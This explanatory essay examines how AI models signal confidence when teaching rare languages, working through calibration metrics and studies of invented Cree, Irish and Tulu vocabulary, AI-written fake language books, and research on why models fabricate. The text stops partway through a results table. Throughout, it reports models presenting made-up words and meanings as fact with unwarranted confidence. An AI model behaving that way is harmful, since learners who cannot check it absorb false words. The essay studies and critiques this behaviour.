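# How an AI model should signal confidence when it teaches something its user cannot check

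## What is calibrated confidence, and why does it matter more when the user cannot check?

Calibration is the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she forecast an 80% chance of rain. The same test applies to AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people now use as tutors. About 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. Most users can manage with a poorly calibrated model because they have other ways to find out when an answer is wrong. But a person studying a subject in which she cannot spot mistakes has almost nothing except the model's confidence to help her decide what to believe.

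Languages with few speakers are the clearest case of a subject where the user cannot check what a model teaches. Some Native American languages have a few dozen fluent speakers and others have none, according to NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026). Suppose someone wants to learn such a language but has no teacher, fluent friend or dictionary. She asks a model, in English, for the words for "river", "sister-in-law" and "to borrow", and it returns a tidy list with a pronunciation guide. Some of the words may be real, but others may be fabrications, meaning false statements that the model produced without basis and presented as fact (many sources call them hallucinations). Models do invent vocabulary in languages that were rare in their training text, and to her an invented word looks just like a real one.

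Developers are already building AI tutors for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) covers ten African languages and starts from a dictionary for each. A learner with no dictionary is worse off than that project's users.

### How errors usually come to light

A user usually catches a wrong answer because she knows enough to find it odd, looks it up, or acts on it and it fails. Faulty code tends to crash, for example, and if a train time is wrong, she finds no train at the platform. She then complains, and the developer learns about the problem.

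None of this works for the vocabulary list. The learner doesn't know what a word in the language ought to look like, so nothing strikes her as odd, and she has no reference to check. If she has no speaker to try a word on, she writes it in a notebook and practises it until she remembers it. People don't complain about errors they haven't found, so a developer who counts complaints could see none for the languages in which the model does worst.

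Learners miss most errors even when they have the means to catch them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its replies. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small cash bonus for reporting problems with a button under every reply. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), the university's own account of the study. Participants who encountered the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

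The study was quasi-experimental and covered statistics, so those figures will not apply directly to vocabulary, but the reasons behind them probably will. Some participants checked a reply only when it clashed with what they already believed, which is sensible for an expert but nearly useless for a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Most public chatbots encourage that assumption because their designers have made them confident and eloquent by default, even when they are making things up, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. A learner with no textbook and nothing to search seems unlikely to do better than 15%.

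*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily identify, which mostly frustrate or distract them, from convincingly worded wrong explanations, which "silently" plant false concepts. The paper assumes, but does not measure, that the silent errors do more harm in the long run. An invented word with a plausible spelling is among the hardest errors to notice.

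### Where an answer and its confidence come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, which adjusts it until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. No separate step checks whether the model has learned a particular fact. After a question about a date, the model is likely to produce a date even if the right one never appeared in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

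After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush and then kept generating text, moving from the governor of Florida to the rights of plant breeders. Instruction tuning fixes this by continuing the same next-token training on carefully chosen examples of questions followed by good answers, from which the model learns to answer questions.

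Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes whole responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people tend to prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or from an automatic check, as when a maths problem has a known solution. Neither source helps much with rare vocabulary, because people who do not speak the language can judge only how an answer reads, and an automatic check needs a trusted set of correct answers.

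Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the pieces of text that make up its answer. Self-consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It is lowest when every answer differs, as when a model gives three different birthdays for one person in three attempts. Verbalised confidence is the confidence the model states in its reply, either as a number or through a hedge such as "probably" or "I think". The learner with her vocabulary list normally sees only verbalised confidence.

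### One hundred vocabulary answers

Suppose the learner asks three models for the same 100 words. The models give identical answers, 40 of which are right, and differ only in the confidence they attach to them. Model A attaches 90% confidence to every answer, and Model B attaches 40%. Model C attaches 80% to 40 of the answers, of which 32 are right, and 13% to the other 60, of which 8 are right.

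The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

A perfect ECE is 0. Model A has a single group with 90% confidence and 40% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.5. Model B's ECE is 0. Model C's is also 0, apart from rounding, because 32 of 40 is 80% and 8 of 60 is about 13%.

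B and C score equally well on this measure, but it is incomplete, because B gives the learner no way to tell a real word from an invented one. B lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Every pair of right and wrong answers ties for Models A and B, so both score 0.5. Model C's 40 right and 60 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,664 of them (32 × 52), and another 672 are ties, which count as 336. Model C therefore scores 2,000 out of 2,400, or 0.83.

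| | Confidence attached | ECE | AUROC | What the learner can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% on all 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Believe everything, and be wrong 60 times |
| Model B | 40% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | Distrust the whole list, with no way to choose from it |
| Model C | 80% on 40, 13% on 60 | about 0 | 0.83 | Keep the 40, and be wrong 8 times |

Model B has a known problem. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, warns that a model which always predicts its own average accuracy can look well calibrated and give no information about which answers are wrong. A model that adds "I'm not certain about this" to every word on the list does the same thing verbally. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that such uniform hedging gives no signal, even when the hedge matches the overall error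 rate. Real models can come close to this. Grimbly cites earlier work in which verbalised confidence became nearly constant in low-resource languages.

Subtracting 50 points from each of Model A's confidence scores turns it into Model B. This helps the learner, who now knows that most of the list is wrong. But no correction of this sort can produce Model C. Grimbly points out that any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, and a model that cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones cannot produce a better order.

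Discrimination also determines how much a model can gain from abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions the model still answers when it declines those it is least sure of. If Model C declines its 60 doubtful answers, its coverage falls to 40% and the error rate among the words it gives falls from 60% to 20%. It also withholds the 8 correct words among those 60. Model B can't lower its error rate this way, because any confidence cut-off lets through either all of its answers or none.

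Even with a decent AUROC, a model that abstains to reduce its errors also loses many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. They place most published AUROCs on realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. Model C, at 0.83, is near the top of that range, but it cannot get below a 20% error rate at any coverage.

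Calibrated confidence matters more when the user cannot check. A learner with a good dictionary could look up all 100 words from any of the three models and end up with the same 40 correct ones, so better calibration would only save her time. A learner without a dictionary has to decide which words to trust. If she keeps those given with high confidence, she gets 100 words from Model A, 60 of them false, or 40 words from Model C, 8 of them false. Yona and colleagues expect more users to be in her position as models improve, because more sophisticated output is harder to verify independently.

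A model can also have a good calibration score overall and be badly calibrated on one subject, because the score is an average over all the test questions. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. It gets 860 of 900 everyday questions right, but only 40 of 100 questions about the rare language. Overall, it gets 900 of 1,000 right, so its ECE is zero. On the vocabulary alone, its ECE is 0.5, the same as Model A's. A developer could report the overall score in good faith, but it wouldn't help the learner judge her list. She needs a measurement on sparse-data subjects, the ones on which the model saw little text in training.

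### Questions in a language and questions about it

Most studies of confidence in low-resource languages don't measure the learner's situation. They mostly test general questions asked in the language, such as a chemistry question in Wolof, whereas a learner might ask in English what the Wolof word for "borrow" is or how the plural works. As Grimbly notes, the studies tend to compare the same translated questions in every language. Grimbly's own main test does this with 500 multiple-choice questions per language, professionally translated from an English exam benchmark. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) draws on Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark with parallel questions in 122 language variants. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, went further and picked questions that need no cultural, regional or dialect knowledge,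 which makes their seven languages easier to compare but excludes anything a language learner would ask.

This design makes sense because parallel questions hold the facts constant, so a difference in confidence has to come from the language or the translation. But errors have different causes in the two situations. When a chemistry question is in Wolof, the model may well be able to answer it in English but misinterpret the Wolof. Grimbly tested this by machine-translating the African-language questions into English, and across eight models accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. The learner's question is already in English, so there is nothing to translate, and if the Wolof word was missing from the training text, rewording the question will not supply it.

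The users differ too. Someone who asks a question in Wolof presumably speaks it, and clumsy phrasing in the reply may alert her to the model's limits. The learner instead gets a word she cannot judge inside fluent English. Her answer is also free text, whereas most of these studies use multiple choice, and Grimbly cautions that the probability of an option letter may not carry over to answers a model composes itself. The calibration results for low-resource languages therefore apply to her only by analogy, and it isn't obvious whether calibration would be better or worse in her case.

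There is less research on questions about languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which turned a linguistic atlas into multiple-choice questions on the grammar, sounds and vocabulary of 2,660 languages. GPT-4o did best of the models tested, though newer models have long since overtaken it. It got 36.7% right, not far from the 40 in 100 of the invented example, and did no better than always picking the most common answer. The study graded the answers for correctness, which gives the learner a reason to be wary of the whole list, as Model B would, but doesn't help them pick out the real words.

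## What do models get wrong about languages they barely know, and why?

A model that has seen little text about a language may give a real word the wrong meaning, make up a word, use a word from a neighbouring language, or misstate the grammar. Researchers have documented all four errors, mostly in models from 2024. A beginner would notice some of them much sooner than others.

### Real words with the wrong meanings

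In 2024 Amazon was selling a series of books listing the "most frequently used" words in various Indigenous languages. Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, checked the opening entries for Plains Cree, a language of the Canadian Prairies for which Arppe's laboratory at the University of Alberta keeps a dictionary. Five of the eight verbs had entirely wrong meanings. *Mîcisow* (someone is having a meal) was translated as "get", and *itêw* (someone is speaking to someone) as "be". Two more were near misses, such as a word for running translated as "come". Only *aya*, "have", was roughly right. Three of the seven nouns were also entirely wrong. *Amisk* (beaver) was translated as "time", and *êkwa* (and) as "thing".

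The sample is only fifteen words, and Arppe labels the report a work in progress. But these words come from the top of the frequency list, where a model should have had the most text to learn from, so there is little reason to expect the later pages to be better. Arppe glanced at some of those pages and saw the same patterns.

Most of the wrong entries are real Cree words, or slightly garbled ones. A learner who checked a Cree dictionary to see whether *amisk* was a real word would find it there and be reassured, unless she also read the definition. The grammar of the example sentences is also wrong. Cree marks the subject on the verb itself, but the book puts a separate pronoun before the verb, as English does.

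To find out how someone might have produced such a book, Arppe asked the free version of ChatGPT for similar lists, and it supplied them every time. In two lists of common verbs, ChatGPT defined *mīcisow* as "to eat", which is about right, but in a list of adjectives it defined the word as "good". It defined *nīhithaw* as "to sleep" and later as "happy", and in the example sentences the word also appeared where the English had "you" and "slowly". When Arppe asked for the thousand most common nouns, ChatGPT gave ten, and the only reason it gave for stopping was the length of the task.

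The list of adjectives is also a problem because Cree barely has adjectives and mostly uses verbs instead. ChatGPT still produced ten, with sentences, because the question implied that they existed.

Arppe first worried that someone had copied the laboratory's own dictionary, then inferred from the resemblance that ChatGPT wrote the books. None of this proves that it did. But whoever wrote them, the replies show the same mixture of real words, near-words and wrong meanings.

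### Invented words that follow the rules

In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini translate three English texts into Irish, and found 73 nouns and verbs in the output that do not exist in Irish.

The researchers designed the test to bring out such words. A pilot with general news had produced none, so they switched to two science articles and a technical TED talk. They also told the models to translate every word except names, and asked for the text again if any English remained. The models therefore had to produce an Irish word for "nacelle" (the housing on top of a wind turbine) whether or not they had learned one, so the totals are not an error rate for everyday Irish.

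The study is useful because the researchers then sorted the inventions by whether they followed the rules of Irish grammar and word formation.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented nouns and verbs | 21 | 52 |
| Per 1,000 tokens of text | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| Obey Irish rules | 15 (71%) | 21 (40%) |
| Break Irish rules | 6 | 31 |

Some of the rule-breaking words are easy to spot. GPT-4o mini translated "you know" as *aknowimid*, which looks like English "acknowledge" with an Irish ending and contains a k, a letter the Irish alphabet doesn't have. A learner in her second week might question it. She would have much more trouble spotting the error in *gaothmhoill*, the same model's word for "windmill". It joins *gaoth*, "wind", to *moill*, "delay", and correctly softens the first consonant of *moill*, which Irish spelling shows by adding an h. The model seems to have used *moill* because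 it sounds like "mill".

A learner without a dictionary can't tell that a word like this is invented, because it has Irish letters, an Irish ending and a recognisable Irish root. Castilho and colleagues think that many of the inventions could pass for real terms in casual reading, partly because Irish speakers adapt English words in the same way. Technical terms are even harder to judge, since even fluent speakers may be unsure of them.

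The stronger model, GPT-4o, made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the mini version, with about 80% fewer rule-breaking words but only about 30% fewer rule-abiding ones. The evidence covers only two models and 73 words, and the researchers did not set out to compare the models. If the pattern holds, though, better models will first stop making the errors that a beginner could catch.

Three of the words GPT-4o invented filled gaps where Irish had no official term, and the researchers call these good attempts. A human translator would also invent a word in these cases, but would probably mention that it was new.

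Irish has a national terminology database and far more text than most small languages. In a language with a few dozen speakers, "borrow" may be as rare in the training text as "nacelle" is in Irish. If so, a model would make up even everyday words. This is an inference from the Irish study, but ChatGPT's replies about Cree are consistent with it. Arppe asked for the most common words and got a lot of what the report calls "Cree-seeming gibberish".

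### Facts about grammar

A learner also needs to know how the language works, for example where the verb goes and how to form a plural. Arčon and colleagues based their multiple-choice test on an atlas of this kind of knowledge, the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, and the models had to pick an option without explaining. The atlas records 192 features, such as whether a language has one word for "hand" and "arm" or two. It has 76,475 entries in all, though no language has an entry for every feature.

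GPT-4o scored 36.7%, well short of the 53.9% it would have scored by always choosing the most common value of each feature. The comparison is a bit harsh, because those values come from the answer key, which the models did not have. Llama 3.3 scored 26.5% and Gemma 3 scored 24.6%, hardly better than the 23.4% expected from random guessing.

Accuracy varies widely between languages. Among 100 languages for which the atlas is fairly complete, GPT-4o got about 70% right for English and Hebrew, 28% for Imonda and 25% for Maricopa. Since it missed about 30% even for English, some of the errors must come from the questions, which reduce complicated grammar to a few technical options. The 45-point gap between English and Maricopa is better evidence of the effect of a lack of text.

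Accuracy rose with the amount of digital material in a language. The rank correlation was 0.73 for GPT-4o in the 100-language sample. It was only 0.23 across all the languages, but many of those have just a handful of recorded features, so their scores are very noisy. Of eight predictors of accuracy, the number of Wikipedia articles in the language was the strongest for all three models, and language family was the weakest. Similarity to English came third.

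The questions had no "I don't know" option, so the scores show how often the models were right when forced to choose, but not whether they would have declined to answer if they could.

### Newer models

The Cree, Irish and atlas studies all used ChatGPT models from 2024. The atlas study also used Llama 3.3 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025). The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and probably have lower error rates, but it is hard to say how much lower because there are few tests of 2026 models on the vocabulary of small languages.

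*Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) tested three models on Tulu, which has over two million speakers in southern India but very little text online. Even when explicitly told to write in Tulu, the models used words from Kannada, a neighbouring language with much more text. This is partly because people often write Tulu in the Kannada script, which makes the two languages hard for a model to tell apart. Telling the models what to avoid reduced the problem. When the researchers deliberately supplied false grammar rules, performance fell by 47 percentage points. The models relied on whatever grammar they were given, evidently because they had learned too little Tulu to override it.

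A learner would be very unlikely to notice a Kannada word in a Tulu lesson, because it is a real word with the right meaning and she might well find it online.

Glossing shows more clearly how errors depend on the amount of data. A gloss labels each meaningful part of a word, such as a stem or a plural ending. *CWoMP* (2026) counted how often GlossLM, a model specialised for this task, produced a label that was not in its training vocabulary for the language. The rate was between 0.4% and 7.1% for six languages, but 44.8% for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia with only a few training sentences. Some of these new labels were correct, such as "police" for an English loanword, so 44.8% is not quite an error rate. Still, GlossLM mostly used labels it had seen when it had enough training data for a language, and produced new ones far more often when it had too little.

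### How the errors spread

An error in a book can reach many more learners than an error in a chat, and the book leaves out any warning that came with the chat. The Plains Cree books were supposedly written by Thomas Bear, a distinguished language expert. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that a journalist looked for Bear and found no trace of him. Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, saw within seconds of reading a sample of the adjectives book that something was wrong. It translated *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and Lewis could not recognise some of the other words. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as entirely machine-written, though such detectors are unreliable.

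Books like this exist for many languages. Becking, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, reports that Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought a book of Ojibwe verbs credited to "Noah Whitecloud". It looked like a great resource at first, but it was full of wrong translations. Similar titles covered Inuktitut and Yurok. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* cites a December 2024 Montreal Gazette report on fake Abenaki books, some of which contained words that were not Abenaki. Arppe also lists Norn, a language of Orkney and Shetland that has no native speakers left to object to errors.

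Complaints had some effect. All three reviews of the Cree adjectives book called it a scam, and Amazon removed it and several other titles after APTN News contacted the company. But other books stayed on sale, and the Ojibwe series disappeared and then came back under new listings. In every case, the people who reported the problem already knew the language. McLeod-Shabogesic worries that new learners may become discouraged when they try to use what they have learned.

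Wikipedia has a similar problem on a larger scale. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), Jacob Judah reports that a new administrator of the Greenlandic edition found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all its articles, many with machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles there were uncorrected machine translations.

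These pages matter beyond their few readers because, for many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text that developers can easily download. A model writes bad text in a language, someone posts it, and the next model trains on it. The evidence for the first two steps is good. The last is harder to observe because developers rarely publish their training data, but Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training text. Small languages are unlikely to be an exception, since they have so little good text to outweigh the bad.

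The loop also weakens the link between the size of a Wikipedia edition and how much models get right about its language. Arčon and colleagues measured size by the number of articles, but a script can add thousands of articles without adding any knowledge of the language.

### Words that appear once in the training text

Bad training text explains only some of the errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model, which has only been pretrained, can be expected to fabricate even if every sentence it learned from was true. They showed that its error rate on a class of facts is, roughly, at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

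The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that no pattern helps. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the questions in the text. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

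error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. S is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining.

Vocabulary fits the main condition fairly well. Nothing about a beaver suggests that the Cree word for it is *amisk*, and knowing the Cree word for "man" doesn't help. The fit isn't perfect, because compounds, loanwords and related languages provide clues.

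Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of the form "this word means that". Of these, 300 each cover a word that appears nowhere else, and the other 700 cover 100 common words, seven times each. S is then 300/1,000, or 0.3, so the leading term of the theorem gives an error rate of at least 30%. Although three quarters of the 400 different words appear only once, S is not 0.75, because N is the number of statements, not the number of different words.

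The reasoning behind the 30% goes back to Alan Turing. If you read the 1,000 statements in random order and 300 of them concern a word that turns up only once, new words are still arriving at a rate of about 30%, so the next statement has about a 30% chance of concerning a word that is not in the text at all. Those missing words cause the errors. A model can memorise the words it saw once and get every one of them right, so they matter here only as a sign of how much is missing.

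The proof then shows that the model must do badly on the missing words:

1. Turn the model into a judge of true and false statements. It accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and otherwise rejects it.
2. Test the judge on a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice the judge's error rate.
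3. Consider a word that is missing from the training text. The model would have come out exactly the same whatever the word meant, so the judge can do no better than a coin flip and is wrong half the time.
4. Twice one half is one, so the model's error rate is at least about as large as the share of questions that concern missing words. That share is approximately S.

For a lexicon this small, however, the theorem gives no useful minimum error rate. When N is 1,000, the third term in the formula is about 2.4, which pushes the lower limit far below zero. No language with a few dozen speakers has a million dictionary entries online, but with a million statements the term would fall to 0.12, and with ten million to 0.04. Given the same share of once-seen words and perfect calibration, the minimum error rates would then be about 18% and 26%.

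Turing's estimate is much more reliable in small samples. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives the estimate's margin of error in its mathematical supplement. For 1,000 statements, the margin is about 19 percentage points at 99% confidence, so between 11% and 49% of questions from the same distribution would concern words that the text never explains. A model that answered all of these questions would get nearly all of them wrong, since there are thousands of possible meanings. This result is weaker than the theorem because it assumes that the model answers, but it makes the 30% estimate a reasonable rough guide.

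The learner would probably see a higher error rate. Text about a language often covers greetings, numbers and family members, but she will eventually also ask for words like "borrow" or "sister-in-law", and her questions will then no longer follow the distribution of the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the questions and the text differ in this way.

The theorem has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations that varied the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Fabrication started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with that share. In principle, a developer could estimate how much a model will fabricate by counting facts in its training data, if the model is well calibrated, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026)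 points out. The developer could do this count for the vocabulary of a single language.

Good calibration leads to fabrication because calibration here concerns the probabilities inside the model. Suppose a base model has no information about what a word means and spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 candidates. Each gets 1 in 5,000, which is perfectly calibrated. But the software has to pick one, and the resulting sentence looks just like one to which the model gave a probability of 99%. Miao and Kearns also found the reverse effect. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the model became less calibrated and in some cases fabricated half as much.

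Fabrication is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a system looking up answers in a fixed database, and returning "I don't know" for any question not in it, would never fabricate. Later training can move a model in that direction, but much of it still rewards guessing.

The distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts also helps to explain the Irish results. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretrained models make few errors on learnable patterns such as spelling and grammar, and many on one-off details. The way Irish forms plurals is a pattern that recurs thousands of times, while the Irish word for "windmill" is a one-off detail. A model that has learned the patterns but not the individual words will produce well-formed words that do not exist, as GPT-4o mostly did. This explanation appears in neither study, but it fits the results of both.

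Using a grammatical pattern and stating a fact about it are different tasks, so the many grammar errors found in the atlas study need not contradict the previous claim. If only one reference grammar describes Maricopa verbs, a statement of where they go in a sentence is about as rare in training data as an obscure person's birthday.

### Familiar names

Most chatbot users are not using a base model. Developers train their assistants to decline some questions, so there must be another reason why the assistants answer so many that they should decline. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, report part of the reason in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

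One group of features represented being unable to answer, and it was active by default. When a question contained a familiar name, "known answer" features suppressed this group and the model answered. So the model said "basketball" when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

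Sometimes this happens without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Their explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model did not know the answer.

The same thing could happen with languages, although the experiments covered people's names in one model of 2024. The question "What is the Plains Cree word for 'borrow'?" contains nothing unfamiliar. Any large model has seen the name Plains Cree many times, and "borrow" far more often, but it may not have learned the Cree word for "borrow". If the mechanism carries over, the question would suppress the refusal just as Karpathy's name did. Asking for the English meaning of an unfamiliar Cree word might be safer, because the word could register as unknown. Researchers could test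 this by asking about the same words in both directions.

### Terms that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how models respond to terms that have no meaning. They recombined pieces of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about such a term must be fabricated. They then asked 23 models about the terms, though not every model got every term, and had another model classify each reply as an abstention or not. Human judges agreed with that model's classifications.

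The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, failed to abstain 6% of the time when asked whether a term existed, but 42% of the time when asked what it meant. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the same questions, at 3% and 33%, so newer models do not always improve. Models also fabricated more when asked where a term's name came from than when asked about dates or places. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because many different origins would sound plausible.

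ChatGPT's ten Cree adjectives look like another case of the same thing. Nearly every question a language learner asks assumes that an answer exists. A learner who asks for the word for "borrow" does not think to ask first whether the language has one, or whether it appeared in the model's training data.

Words in small languages are real even if a model has never come across them, so Jung and Gonen tested whether invented terms are a fair stand-in for rare ones. Across eight models and several kinds of question, they compared invented terms with real terms that appear at most 15 times in the documents and with common ones that appear at least 500 times. Abstention rates for invented terms correlated at 0.78 with those for rare terms, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. The mix of ways in which models declined, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting a different term, was also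 much the same for invented and rare terms but clearly different for common ones.

This is decent evidence that a model treats a rare term much like one that does not exist, but the correlation is between abstention rates, so it does not show how many answers about rare terms were wrong. All the terms were English or looked like English, so applying the result to Cree or Tulu vocabulary is an inference. Many consumer chatbots also search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen found that this often helps chatbots abstain, but expect it to help less in other languages, where a search may find nothing even for a real word.

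Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read closely, 11 contained a fabrication about something else. For example, Mistral 7B correctly replied that the made-up "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, but then invented a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

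## How well do a model's internal probabilities track its errors when data are sparse?

A model that invents a Cree word may still have given it a low probability, as a well-calibrated base model would. If these probabilities stayed reliable through later training, a developer could use them to mark doubtful words on the learner's list, even when the reply contains no hint of doubt.

Researchers have tested whether a model's internal probabilities track its errors in more than a hundred languages. The results are mostly discouraging, though some signals are still useful. In all the multilingual studies below, researchers asked general questions in a language rather than questions about the language, and some of the languages are not low-resource.

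### Reading confidence from an answer

A model's confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. Grimbly gave the model a question with four options and told it to reply with only the letter of the correct one. To answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including A, B, C and D. Suppose A gets 42%, B gets 14%, C and D get 7% each, and the other 30% goes to tokens that are not options. The four letters total 70%, so the model's confidence in A is 42 ÷ 70, or 60%. Because models can be biased towards a position in the list, Grimbly asked every question four times and rotated the options.

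Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the Cree word for "beaver" might write "amisk", "The word is amisk" or "Cree speakers say amisk", and the answer's probability is split among these wordings. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, which can be low even when the model would almost always answer "amisk". The product also shrinks as the reply gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token reply has a probability of 59% and a ten-token reply 35%.

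Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% for both replies. But most of the tokens in "The word is amisk" don't depend on what the word for beaver is, so the mean can stay high even when the model is guessing the only word that matters.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way around this, which is to measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used a later version. They drew several replies to the same question, used a second model to group the replies with similar meanings, and added up the probabilities in each group. They then calculated the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

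entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

If replies giving *amisk* have 80% of the probability and those giving one other word have 20%, the entropy is 0.5. If five words have 20% each, the entropy is 1.6, which indicates more uncertainty. The weak point for a small language such as Cree is the second model, which may be no better at it than the first. For single words, comparing the spellings would probably be enough.

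Self-consistency is simpler still, and a user can measure it without access to the model's probabilities. Some of ChatGPT's Cree would have failed this check, since it defined *nīhithaw* as "to sleep" and later as "happy". But a model can also make the same mistake every time, which the check would miss. The Irish non-word *gaothmhoill* looks like it came from applying a rule to English "windmill", and a model that applies the rule again will get the same word.

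Findings on self-consistency, the agreement between a model's sampled answers, are mixed even for better-documented subjects. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) reports that it gave the most reliable calibration of the methods compared. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their working before they answer. With a moderate number of samples, self-consistency separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' stated confidence did. Combining the two signals, with only two samples, raised AUROC by up to 0.12 on average. The signals complemented each other best in mathematics, so vocabulary, which a model must recall rather than work out, may benefit less.

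A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Text passes through a stack of layers, often about 30 of them, and after each layer the model's state is a long list of numbers. The researchers record these numbers for thousands of questions, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit a formula that predicts the mark from the numbers:

confidence = σ(v · h + b)

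Here h is the list of numbers, v is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Factual confidence of LLMs* found trained probes the most reliable of the estimators it compared. Probes require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, and an answer key to train on, which small languages often lack.

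### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly's main test covers languages from Swahili and Hausa to Twi and Ewe, and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. The exam questions were in the African languages and the instructions were in English. These are the averages for token probability:

| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 35% |
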